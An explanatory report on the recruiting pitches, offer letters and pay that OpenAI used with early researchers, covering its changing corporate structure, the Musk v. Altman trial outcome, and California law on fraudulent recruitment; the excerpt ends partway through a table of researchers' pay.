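# What AI laboratories promised the people they recruited: offers, pitches and employee testimony

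## Background: OpenAI's changing structure and the lawsuit that opened its records

Artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories recruit researchers with money and with claims about their purpose. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, based its early pitch to recruits largely on claims that a nonprofit would stay in control, that the laboratory would share its research and that safety would come first. Some people who joined in those years now say the company broke its promises. Its lawyers say it remains a mission-driven organisation.

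Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, and Google DeepMind, which grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014, recruit from the same small pool as OpenAI with their own pitches, but much less of what they told candidates has become public. OpenAI's record is fuller because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company, and the case brought out internal emails, a private journal and days of sworn testimony. To interpret this material, a reader needs to know what kind of legal entity OpenAI was when each person joined and how little the court decided.

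### Why researchers were scarce

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They used a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Large companies immediately wanted the method, but very few people could make it work. Much of the skill wasn't in textbooks, and students learned it over the years of a doctorate in a handful of university groups. Companies could therefore hire experts away from each other with higher salaries, but they could not quickly train more. Google bought the Toronto researchers' small company in 2013 and DeepMind a year later, both largely for their staff. By 2015 perhaps a few hundred people in the world could lead the field's most advanced work.

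OpenAI was not going to outbid Google for researchers, but unlike Google it could offer them a laboratory without shareholders. Its launch announcement described research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". This could appeal to researchers who worried about where the technology was heading or who wanted to publish, and it cost OpenAI no money. David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified that people who work for nonprofits customarily accept less than they could earn elsewhere because they value the mission. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, which reported his testimony, adds that OpenAI's founders seem to have thought this custom did not extend to the very best researchers in Silicon Valley. The first recruits did accept less than the largest companies would have paid. By 2017, though, the founders were convinced that they needed a for-profit arm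 to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

An organization that offers purpose in place of higher pay needs recruits to believe that the purpose will last. Nonprofit status helped OpenAI with this, because the law limits what a charity may do with its assets. But a nonprofit has no shares, so it cannot offer equity (shares or share-like rights), which start-ups usually use to make up for modest salaries. This limited what OpenAI could pay, and its nonprofit status also kept out investors at a time when the cost of computing was climbing.

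### Who controlled OpenAI, and when

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no owners. Its board, co-chaired by Musk and Sam Altman, had final authority over everything. "Nonprofit control" means that a nonprofit's board has this authority over the organisation that builds and sells the AI.

Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had the first serious argument about changing OpenAI's structure in August and September 2017. They discussed a new structure for six weeks and failed to agree. Altman and Brockman later testified that Musk demanded control, tried to merge OpenAI into his car company Tesla when they refused, and stopped funding OpenAI. Musk says his co-founders decided on a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it. He left the board in February 2018.

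Two months later OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles under four headings. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On broad benefit, OpenAI committed to using any influence over AGI for everyone's good and to avoiding undue concentration of power. On safety, it made an unusual commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values and caution and came close to building AGI first. On research leadership, it argued that it must work at the leading edge of the technology to have any influence on its effects. On cooperation, it committed to working with other research and policy institutions. The Charter does not fix OpenAI's legal form, and a recruit who read it in 2018 would have learned little about who could hold the organisation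 to these principles.

In March 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and staff could now hold a stake, but their returns were capped, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times the money they put in. Only a minority of the board's directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Musk's lawyers later argued that the nonprofit became a "shell" from this point, because its employees and intellectual property moved into the company.

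In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the Charter and the company's legal documents did not account for the power employees had because they were so hard to replace.

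A year later OpenAI's leaders set out to end nonprofit control. Under the plan they published in December 2024, the capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would receive shares and spend its wealth on charitable work in fields such as health and education. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025) reports that the company had hoped for a fairly straightforward process but met resistance from Musk, former employees and nonprofit leaders, some of whom asked regulators to stop it. On 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

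The restructuring OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 kept the public benefit corporation and dropped the caps on returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the company, and Microsoft holds about 27%. The Foundation's control rests on its right to appoint and remove the company's directors. It is unclear how much this right matters in practice, because the two boards are identical except for one person. Local News Matters calls the chance that one board would overrule the other theoretical, which seems fair as long as their membership doesn't change.

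| Date of joining | What OpenAI was | Who had final authority |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to March 2019 | A nonprofit (with the Charter from April 2018) | The nonprofit's board |
| March 2019 to December 2024 | A capped-profit company under the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | The same, with a public plan to end nonprofit control | The nonprofit's board |
| May to October 2025 | The same, after the plan's reversal | The nonprofit's board |
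| Since 28 October 2025 | A public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation's board, through its power over the company's directors |

The right-hand column hardly changes. Anyone told since 2015 that a nonprofit controlled OpenAI was told something formally true. People dispute whether that control remained meaningful in practice, and they also dispute the five months in which the company's leaders proposed to end it.

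### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, and then in the federal court in Oakland on 5 August 2024. The federal case is *Musk v. Altman*, which some reports call *Musk v. OpenAI*. It centred on the idea of a charitable trust. Piedmont Exedra's *Judge’s ruling gives Musk green light to press forward* explains that a nonprofit's assets may carry special restrictions because of their charitable purpose. Musk argued that the money he gave in OpenAI's first years, counted at trial as $38 million, carried such restrictions. Fortune (2025) summarised the dispute as whether he had made a binding agreement to that effect with Altman and Brockman. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's conversion while the case ran, but on her own initiative she expedited the charitable-trust claim, reasoning that the public had an interest in a quick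 answer.

Only three of Musk's dozens of claims went to trial. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching the trust and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He asked the court to award OpenAI's nonprofit, rather than him, up to $134 billion, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and undo the 2025 conversion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came without conditions, that he had himself supported a for-profit subsidiary, and that he was suing to damage a competitor of xAI, the AI company he had launched in 2023.

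The trial opened on 27 April 2026 and included 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses. Gonzalez Rogers had split it into two phases, liability and then remedies, and had limited the nine jurors to an advisory role, which meant she could adopt their verdict or set it aside.

On 18 May the jurors took less than two hours to find, unanimously, that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim, so it was late if it arose before the summer of 2021. OpenAI's side pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk's side answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until a $10 billion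 investment by Microsoft in 2023 removed the caps on profit. (OpenAI was still describing its structure as capped-profit in May 2025.) Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide the question before trial because she considered it a factual dispute.

Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict that same morning, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. She ruled that the claims "are dismissed as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that a written ruling would follow. Musk then announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, though reports of the verdict don't mention a filing. A party normally has to wait to appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim, and most of Musk's claims, along with OpenAI's counterclaims, were still pending. His lead lawyer, Steven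 Molo, planned to ask for permission to appeal early. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, and appeals courts do tend to leave findings of fact alone.

Both sides claimed more from the verdict than it contains. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts". Musk wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and that the only question was when. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows answers only about the time limit. The jurors also did not reach OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, under which a claimant's own misconduct can defeat the claim. For this defence, OpenAI alleged that Musk had tried to hire away its employees for a rival AI business.

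The outcome is not evidence for or against any claim about what OpenAI promised its staff. The ruling established only that Musk waited too long to sue, and the case concerned promises to a donor rather than to employees. At a hearing in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers said that a jury would have to decide whether Altman promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit. The jury in May did not decide that question. Even a finding in Musk's favour would not have established what anyone told an engineer weighing a job offer in 2016 or 2021.

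What the case did produce is a public record, and its parts differ in how hard anyone has tested them. Some are documents from the time, such as the journal in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The rest consists of later statements, and four legal terms cover most of what follows:

- An amicus brief is a filing in which someone who is not a party to a case offers to help the court, which decides whether to accept it.
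- A declaration is a written statement of fact that its author makes under penalty of perjury.
- In a deposition, a witness answers lawyers' questions under oath before the trial, usually with no judge in the room.
- Cross-examination is questioning by the lawyer for the opposing side, whose aim is to expose gaps and motives in what the witness has said.

Twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief in the case on 11 April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end nonprofit control. Opposing lawyers do not question people when they file such a brief, whereas Savitt questioned Musk in front of the jury.

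## When a recruiting pitch is a promise

A recruiting pitch is anything a laboratory or its staff tell a candidate, in writing or in speech, to persuade them to join. A pitch can later become a broken promise only if it includes a claim about the future. If a recruiter told someone in 2021 that "the nonprofit controls the company", nothing OpenAI did in 2025 could make that statement false, but if the recruiter said "the nonprofit will always control the company", OpenAI's later actions could.

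### Five kinds of statement

A recruiter may make a promise, state a present intention, describe the lab's current structure, make a prediction or offer general praise. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would make it false, or break it | When anyone could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about the future | "The nonprofit will always control the company." | The nonprofit loses control | On any later date |
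| Present intention | "We intend to keep the nonprofit in control." | The speaker had no such intention | On the day, from evidence of what the speaker was planning |
| Present structure | "The nonprofit controls the company." | The nonprofit's board lacked final authority | On the day, from the company's legal documents |
| Prediction | "I expect the nonprofit to be in control in ten years." | The nonprofit is no longer in control by then | In ten years |
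| General praise | "This is the lab that really cares about humanity." | Nothing definite | Never |

A promise and a prediction can use the same words. "The nonprofit will always control the company" is a promise if the speaker undertakes to keep it that way, and a prediction if the speaker merely thinks it will stay that way. One test is whether, if the nonprofit lost control, the speaker would have to answer to the listener for the failure or only admit to having been wrong. Candidates rarely ask which of the two they are hearing, and years later neither they nor the speaker may be sure.

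Suppose a founder tells a recruit that the laboratory intends to publish its research, means it, and changes her mind three years later. The recruit may feel badly treated, but what the founder said was true when she said it. To show that a founder lied, a recruit would need evidence of what she was thinking at the time. Records from that time, such as emails or a journal, are therefore more useful than anything the founder did afterwards.

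An accurate description of the present can still mislead. A candidate might worry about commercial pressure while the recruiter knows that the company's leaders are drafting a plan to end nonprofit control. If the recruiter answers that the nonprofit controls the company, the answer is true, but it reassures the candidate about a future that the recruiter has reason to doubt. What the recruiter knew would matter in judging pitches to people whom OpenAI recruited shortly before December 2024, when its leaders published such a plan.

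General praise is the hardest part of a recruiting pitch to hold a laboratory to. "Safety comes first here" doesn't specify what the laboratory would have to do to violate it, even though it sounds firmer than "we care about safety". The claim becomes testable once it includes an action, such as "we will delay any model that fails this test".

Whatever the kind of statement, it also matters whether the speaker had the authority to bind the organisation. An engineer talking to a candidate over lunch can describe or praise the laboratory, but can't commit its board to anything. Even a chief executive's authority has limits. An OpenAI executive who promised lasting nonprofit control was promising how the nonprofit's board would vote. A board can usually reverse its predecessors' decisions, within the limits set by charity law and regulators, so very few people were ever in a position to promise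 that an arrangement would be permanent.

The other question is whether the candidate relied on what the recruiter said. A candidate who asked about nonprofit control, got an answer and then turned down a better-paid job probably relied on that answer. Someone who joined to work with a particular colleague, and would have come anyway, did not rely on it, even if the recruiter lied.

### What employees believe an employer owes them

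People form expectations of an employer from much more than explicit promises. Organisational researchers use the term "psychological contract" for what an employee believes the employer owes them, written down or not. The term dates from the 1960s, and Denise Rousseau gave it its modern definition in 1989, as an individual's belief that they and the organisation have obligations to each other. The organisation need not share this belief or even know about it.

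Early work on psychological contracts dealt mainly with employers offering money and social goods, such as loyalty and belonging, in return for work. In *Violations of principle* (2003), Thompson and Bunderson proposed adding "ideological currency": an employer can also offer commitment to a cause, and an employee may accept lower wages or work harder in exchange. This helps explain why employees who received all their salary and shares on time can still feel cheated when their employer abandons a principle, even though that principle was supposed to benefit other people.

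The idea of ideological currency fits how some former OpenAI staff describe their own case. Todor Markov, a former researcher, wrote in an affidavit that OpenAI had used its Charter as "something to attract and retain idealistic talent", according to The Decoder. He was accusing OpenAI of recruiting people with a commitment it did not intend to honour. His statement is good evidence of what he came to believe about the Charter, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI's leaders meant by it.

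There is some evidence that employees respond to an employer's ideological commitments. *Ideological currency in psychological contracts* (2011), a study of middle managers in Dutch education, found that how fully an employer had met its ideological obligations helped explain how much managers felt they owed in return, even after accounting for other factors. Schools are very different from AI laboratories, and a statistical association doesn't show which feeling produced the other.

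Beliefs about what an employer owes can also come from outside the employer. *How work ideologies shape the psychological contracts of professional employees*, Bunderson's study of doctors, suggests that professionals judge an organisation both by its duties as an administrator and by the ideals of their profession. AI researchers may do the same. Many trained in universities, where publishing is normal, and could feel that a laboratory owed them open publication even if no recruiter had mentioned it.

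A psychological contract, meaning a recruit's beliefs about what they and the laboratory owe each other, does not in itself create a legal duty. A recruit may sincerely believe in an obligation that the laboratory never took on, or miss one that it did. When a former employee says that a company broke its promises, they may be describing those beliefs accurately without establishing what anyone said.

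### What a researcher would have to prove in California

A dispute over OpenAI's recruiting would probably come under Californian law. Most jobs in the state are "at will", meaning either side may end the employment at any time and for almost any reason. Offer letters often add that the written terms are the whole agreement. The California Court of Appeal's *White v. Smule, Inc* (2022) describes a typical letter from a music-app company, which stated that promises outside it "are not valid and are not binding". The California Supreme Court (2013) explained that nobody may use outside evidence to change or add to the terms of a final written agreement. An ordinary claim for breach of contract based on something a recruiter said about the mission would therefore probably fail.

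Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce a clear promise without a contract if someone reasonably and foreseeably relied on it and lost out as a result. It suits the case of a person who resigns from one job because of a firm offer of another, which the new employer then withdraws. Mission claims are harder to enforce this way, because "We will benefit humanity" is not a clear promise, and a candidate who has signed a letter disclaiming any promises made outside it will struggle to show that relying on one was reasonable.

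A fraud claim is more promising because it doesn't depend on whether the promise was enforceable as a contract. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Lazar v. Superior Court (Rykoff-Sexton, Inc.)* (1996). Andrew Lazar was president of his family's restaurant-equipment company in New York. Rykoff-Sexton spent months persuading him to move to Los Angeles. He wanted assurances of job security and substantial pay rises. The company gave him those assurances and also said it was financially strong. When he asked for a written contract, the company said he didn't need one because "our word is our bond".

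Lazar alleged that the company knew all of this was false. He said it had just had its worst economic performance in recent history, was planning a merger that would eliminate his job, and had a policy limiting annual pay rises to 2 or 3 percent. It dismissed him about two years after he arrived. The case reached the Supreme Court before trial, so the judges had to assume his allegations were true. They let his fraud claim go ahead.

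A promise is different from a statement of intention, but anyone who promises to do something implies that they intend to do it. If they don't, they have misstated a fact about their present intentions, and that can be fraud. Breaking a promise that was sincere when made is not fraud, however much harm it does.

The court also explained why lies told to recruits differ from lies told to staff whom a company wants to remove. An employer can dismiss a worker openly, so a worker tricked into resigning may be no worse off. But Rykoff-Sexton could not make Lazar leave New York without his consent, which he alleged it got by lying.

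An at-will agreement does not fully protect an employer from a claim that it lied to a recruit. In *Agosta v. Astor* (2004), as summarised by the law firm Proskauer, an employer went back on the agreed pay within a month and dismissed the recruit two days later. The appeal court let his fraud claim proceed although he had signed an at-will agreement. Justia's *Lacagnina v. Comprehend Systems, Inc* (2018) reports a similar ruling about founders who allegedly never meant to honour the pay terms they promised. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the recruit in *Helmer v. Bingham Toyota Isuzu* (2005) won a judgment of about $1.2 million against a car dealership that had falsely promised him $70,000 a year, although he had no employment contract and his dismissal was lawful. All three cases concerned promises about pay, which are much easier to define than promises about a mission.

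California Labor Code section 970 forbids anyone to persuade a person to move into, out of or within the state for work by making knowingly false statements about certain matters, including the kind, character or existence of the work, how long it will last and what it pays. The rule dates from 1937, and breaking it is a misdemeanour (Micheli, 2023, *Improperly Soliciting Employees in California*). The legislature wanted to protect migrant workers, but courts apply the section to professionals too. A successful claimant gets double damages.

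*White v. Smule* shows how section 970 works alongside at-will employment. Kenneth White moved his family from Washington State to the San Francisco area to build and lead a team of project managers. Smule eliminated his job five months later. The California Court of Appeal held that he could not reasonably have relied on assurances of long-term employment, because he had knowingly signed an at-will agreement. But the court revived his case because he might reasonably have relied on what the company told him about the role itself. The court wrote that an at-will employer "does not have carte blanche to lie" to get someone to accept a job, a line quoted in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide to the state's employment law.

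Suppose, then, that a researcher sued a laboratory for fraud over claims about its mission. The researcher would have to prove five things:

- The laboratory made a false statement, or concealed something that it should have disclosed. "The nonprofit controls the company" would not do, since it was formally true of OpenAI throughout. General praise is too vague. A promise or a statement of intention might work.
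- The speaker knew that it was false. This is where a mission claim would most often fail. A founder who promised lasting nonprofit control in 2016 may have meant it, and a change of plan in 2019 or 2024 doesn't prove otherwise. The researcher would need something like the merger plan in Lazar's case, under way while the company was recruiting.
- The speaker wanted the candidate to rely on it. This is usually the easy part, since persuading candidates is what a pitch is for.
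- The candidate did rely on it, and with good reason. Lawyers for the laboratory would point to the offer letter, and to any public document that described the structure and how the board could change it.
- The candidate lost something as a result. Courts can compensate a researcher for the cost of moving or for income from a job they gave up. But staff who hold equity may be richer because the company moved away from its original structure, and the harm they complain of falls largely on the public.

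Under section 970 the researcher would also have to show a change of residence. *CACI No. 2710. Solicitation of Employee by Misrepresentation* (2025), the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, makes this part of the claim. The false statement would have to concern one of the matters listed in the statute. A laboratory that hired someone for safety research, knowing that it would put them to work on products, may have misrepresented the kind of work. It is much less clear that the company's legal form is part of the "character" of an engineer's job when the daily tasks match the recruiter's description.

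In *Lazar*, the California Supreme Court repeated that anyone who sues a company for fraud must state, before trial, who made the false statements, what authority they had to speak, whom they spoke to, what they said or wrote, and when. Few people could remember a recruiting lunch from ten years ago well enough to supply all of that.

### The nearest real case

No employee of an AI laboratory appears to have sued for fraudulent recruitment or under section 970, though a dispute that went to private arbitration or settled quietly would be hard to find. Musk sued as a donor over a promise about OpenAI's mission, not over a job.

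The closest case to an employee suing over a recruiting pitch is against Musk's xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in April 2024, sued both companies in a California court on 9 June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, says he believed xAI would take safety seriously because of Musk's public warnings about AI. Before accepting the job, he asked to speak to Guodong Zhang, a co-founder, and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser. The complaint calls these conversations important to his decision and says he chose xAI over its competitors largely because of "its espoused commitment to AI safety and ethics".

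Kim alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless" and dismissed him in September 2025 for raising concerns about the company's chatbot, Grok. The allegations remain untested. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

The recruiting conversations are background in this case. Kim makes two claims of whistleblower retaliation and one each of wrongful dismissal, unfair competition and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into every contract. His lawyers argue that this duty covers any promise that a reasonable person in Kim's position would have thought was included. But they rely on the promise of equity, and say that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting (becoming fully his).

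His lawyers might have left out fraud for good reasons. The complaint sets out what Kim said and asked before he joined, but not what Zhang or Hendrycks answered, so it identifies no false statement. It also doesn't mention him relocating. And according to the complaint, Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored him. If so, Musk may have meant what he said publicly about safety, which would make it harder to show that xAI lied to recruits.

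### From "a former employee says so" to "the laboratory promised it"

A historian can accept weaker evidence than a court, and need not ask whether anyone lost money. A laboratory may have made a promise to someone who would have joined anyway, and it may have broken a promise that it sincerely meant. But getting from one former employee's account to a promise by the laboratory still takes six premises:

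1. The employee heard the words while deciding whether to join. Staff also absorb a company's account of itself from colleagues and the press, often after they arrive.
2. The employee remembers the words accurately. What people recall an employer owing them can drift over the years, and "controls" can easily become "will always control".
3. The employee is reporting that memory sincerely, though money or a job at a rival may give them reason to shade it.
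4. The speaker had the authority to commit the laboratory.
5. The speaker meant the words as a commitment, and wasn't describing, predicting or praising.
6. Other recruits heard much the same. Otherwise the laboratory promised something to one person, which is a smaller claim than that it promised it to its staff.

The conclusion can be doubtful even if each of the six premises is quite likely. If each had a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, all six would be true only about 53% of the time. At 80% each, that falls to about 26%. Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real conversation, so these figures only illustrate how quickly modest doubts add up.

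Documents remove some of the doubt about whether a pitch was a promise. A dated offer letter shows exactly what the laboratory told the candidate, and someone with authority has usually signed it. If the same paragraph appears in every letter from that year, it also shows what other recruits read. An email in which a founder explains the structure to a candidate is nearly as good evidence, but only for that candidate. A public charter shows the exact wording, but not whether a given recruit saw it before joining or whether its authors meant a particular sentence as a commitment.

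Additional witnesses mainly help show whether the pitch was recalled accurately and whether it was typical. If several people who joined in different years and haven't compared notes recall a recruiter telling them that the nonprofit would stay in control, they are less likely to all be mistaken. If they have discussed it for years, or signed a statement that one lawyer drafted, their agreement is weaker evidence. No number of witnesses can settle what the recruiter intended, because none of them could observe it.

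## Offer letters and pay: what the first recruits were given in writing

No signed offer letter from OpenAI's first months appears to be public. The closest substitute is an email that Greg Brockman sent to Musk on 22 November 2015, about three weeks before the launch, which is reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Brockman attached the offer letter template and pasted in the note he had been sending to candidates with it.

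### The offer of November 2015

The salary was $175,000. In his note, Brockman told candidates to expect two more documents. One was a letter granting them 0.25% of each "batch" at Y Combinator (YC), the start-up investor that Altman then ran. YC funds new companies in groups and takes a stake in each, so a recruit would get a small share of every group YC funded during their employment. The other was an agreement covering at-will employment, confidential information, ownership of inventions and arbitration. The arbitration terms would have kept most later disputes out of public view. The rest of the note covered health, dental and vision insurance, unlimited holiday with a recommended four weeks a year, paid parental leave, paid conference trips and help with visas.

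Brockman wrote nothing in the note about a nonprofit, safety, publishing research or who would control the organisation. That isn't very surprising, since a covering note usually deals with practical matters and candidates had presumably heard the pitch in conversation. The compilation reproduces the note but not the attached letter, which may have included more about the project's purpose.

Brockman called the document a "YCR offer letter", apparently meaning YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm, and he referred to the project as "YC AI". OpenAI did not legally exist until 8 December, according to the certificate of incorporation filed with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Anyone who signed in November accepted a job on a project whose name and structure the founders were still discussing.

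The certificate contains the kind of commitment that Brockman's note lacks. It irrevocably dedicates OpenAI's property to charitable purposes, rules out private gain, and commits the organisation to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". But it was filed with the state of Delaware, and there is no sign that recruits received it with their offers.

### The safety clause that Altman planned

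Two days before Brockman's email, Altman had described to Musk something much closer to a written promise. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and Altman said "we will reference this in the researchers' employment contracts". OpenAI (2024) later published the exchange to show that Musk had doubts about the nonprofit structure from the start.

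A researcher could have checked whether OpenAI followed such a clause by finding out whether the board had voted before a release. But the board could still have approved anything, and someone would have had to decide which technologies were dangerous enough to need a vote. The reference in the contracts might also have been meant mainly to stop researchers from releasing work on their own, which would make it more a duty that staff owed to OpenAI than a promise that OpenAI made to them.

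There is no evidence that OpenAI carried out either part of the plan. Its 11-page bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, do not mention dangerous technology or require a vote before a release. The directors had general authority over the organisation's activities, so they could have blocked a release, but no rule obliged anyone to ask them. OpenAI submitted these bylaws to California's attorney general in August 2017, on a form that asked for the current version, so they apparently still had no safety clause then. The directors, who were the organisation's only members, could also amend the bylaws, so they could have removed a safety clause if one had been added.

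There is less evidence about the contracts. Brockman does not mention a safety clause in his note, though the letter or the confidentiality agreement could have included one. But any contract that cited the planned bylaw would have cited a bylaw that did not exist.

Musk's reply to Altman did not address the safety clause. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC, and he thought combining YC stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". Other parts of Altman's plan changed too. He had intended Sutskever to join him and Musk on the board, but the 2017 registration form does not list Sutskever as a director. The founders may have dropped the safety clause deliberately or lost it while revising the plan.

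### The launch announcement as a recruiting text

The public announcement of 11 December 2015 contained much more about purpose than Brockman's note, and it was written with recruits in mind. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk told Altman on 8 December, adding that he was not sure Brockman understood this. That was a little unfair, because Brockman had written in November that the message mainly had to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk had then suggested aiming the post more at the general public and linking to a longer version for recruiting.

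Musk and Altman each admitted in a draft opening that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". Both argued that the goal and the structure were right, and hoped that this was what mattered most "to the best in the field". The version that OpenAI (2015) published keeps the appeal to the best in the field but replaces the admission about pay with "the work is difficult". The drafts make it clearer than the published text does that researchers were meant to accept less money because they approved of the goal and the nonprofit structure.

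This shows that the structure was part of the pitch. But "we believe the goal and the structure are right" is an opinion. At most, a recruit could infer that the founders had no immediate plan to change the structure.

The announcement also said that the founders and other donors had committed $1 billion. Brockman's draft had evidently said $100 million, but Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He said the commitment was real and that he would cover whatever others did not. The tax filings collected on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show about $138 million in contributions to the nonprofit from 2016 to 2024. The announcement warned that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years, and the capped-profit company later gave it another way to raise funds. But a recruit who took the $1 billion as a sign of financial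 security was relying on money that mostly never reached the nonprofit.

Copies of this public document differ slightly. The one that Conn (2015) posted on launch day, in *OpenAI Announced*, has a sentence about distributing AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", while OpenAI's website now has only "as possible". The older copy is better evidence of what recruits read in 2015.

### The counteroffers and the $100,000 raise

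On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI. He wrote that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main research conference. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the recruits were "all motivated by the mission" but that a raise would signal that OpenAI would take care of them over time.

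Brockman wrote in an email of 21 February 2016 that, the day after the launch, OpenAI had raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. It had told them that it was financially committed to them "as the lab becomes successful", and had asked each of them for "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers".

This is the clearest exchange of promises about money and loyalty in the surviving correspondence about early recruits. The recruits made quite specific promises. Beyond the raise, OpenAI assured them only that it would look after them, without giving an amount or date. An employee could easily have believed that OpenAI owed them a share of any future success, although as a nonprofit it had no equity to give.

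The raise also makes it less clear that the mission held the team together. Altman reported that same day that the recruits felt great and were saying "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. He may have been right about their motives, but he was relaying their words to a major funder, and OpenAI still raised their salaries by 57%.

### What a new hire gave up in February 2016

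Brockman wrote the February email because he was unsure how much to offer the next group of recruits. The standard offer was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 annual bonus, with the bonus available in cash or as stock in YC or SpaceX. The bonus depended on a performance review and could range from nothing to well over $125,000.

One candidate, Andrew Tulloch, was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in unvested stock. OpenAI's standard package was $300,000 if he earned the normal bonus, a cut of $500,000, or about 63%. With no bonus, the cut would have been $625,000, or 78%. To match Facebook, OpenAI would have had to pay him five times the normal bonus every year.

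The equity option made the offer look better. According to Brockman, $125,000 was equivalent to 12 basis points of YC stock, or 0.12%. Recruits would have to wait about eight years before they could sell it, so he applied a discount of 20% a year and put the eventual value at "more like $750k". He seems to have calculated it this way:

- Taking 20% off an amount eight times leaves about 17% of it, because 0.8 multiplied by itself eight times is 0.168.
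- If $125,000 is 17% of the eventual value, that value is $125,000 ÷ 0.168, or about $745,000.

The more usual method is to divide by 1.2 for each year of waiting, so $125,000 corresponds to about $537,000 after eight years. Both figures are what the stock would have to be worth later to justify a present value of $125,000, not forecasts based on how YC's companies were doing.

Brockman said the $750,000 figure "sounds a lot more impressive", but admitted that the stock was hard to value. Adding that figure to the salary would not give a fair comparison with Tulloch's pay at Facebook. OpenAI's offer would seem higher, but the comparison would mix 2024 money with 2016 money and ignore any growth in Facebook's shares over those years. A candidate who heard only the $750,000 number would have had a poor idea of the pay cut.

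Paying people in YC stock was meant to reduce conflicts of interest. In June 2015 Altman had proposed giving researchers a financial upside "uncorrelated to what they build". A researcher holding YC shares would profit if YC's start-ups did well, but would gain nothing directly from OpenAI releasing a product too early. The pay therefore reflected some of the founders' stated purpose, though Brockman's note to candidates did not explain this.

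Brockman asked Musk whether to keep Tulloch's low offer unchanged and tell him to join only if he was "excited enough to take that kind of paycut", since others had given up more. Musk preferred to pay more. "We need to do what it takes to get the top talent," he answered, and said OpenAI could revisit existing staff's pay later if necessary.

### How large the sacrifices were

Pay cuts varied greatly, and some well-known recruits may not have taken one. In the table, the outside figures for the first four researchers come from Brockman's February email. Sutskever's comes from his testimony at the 2026 trial, as reported by Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The amounts OpenAI paid in 2016 come from its tax filing.

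| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere | Pay or offer at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 a year in total, offered by DeepMind | $275,000 in 2016 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 a year at Google, mostly in stock | $808,243 in 2016, starting in March |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock | $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus, offered in 2016 |
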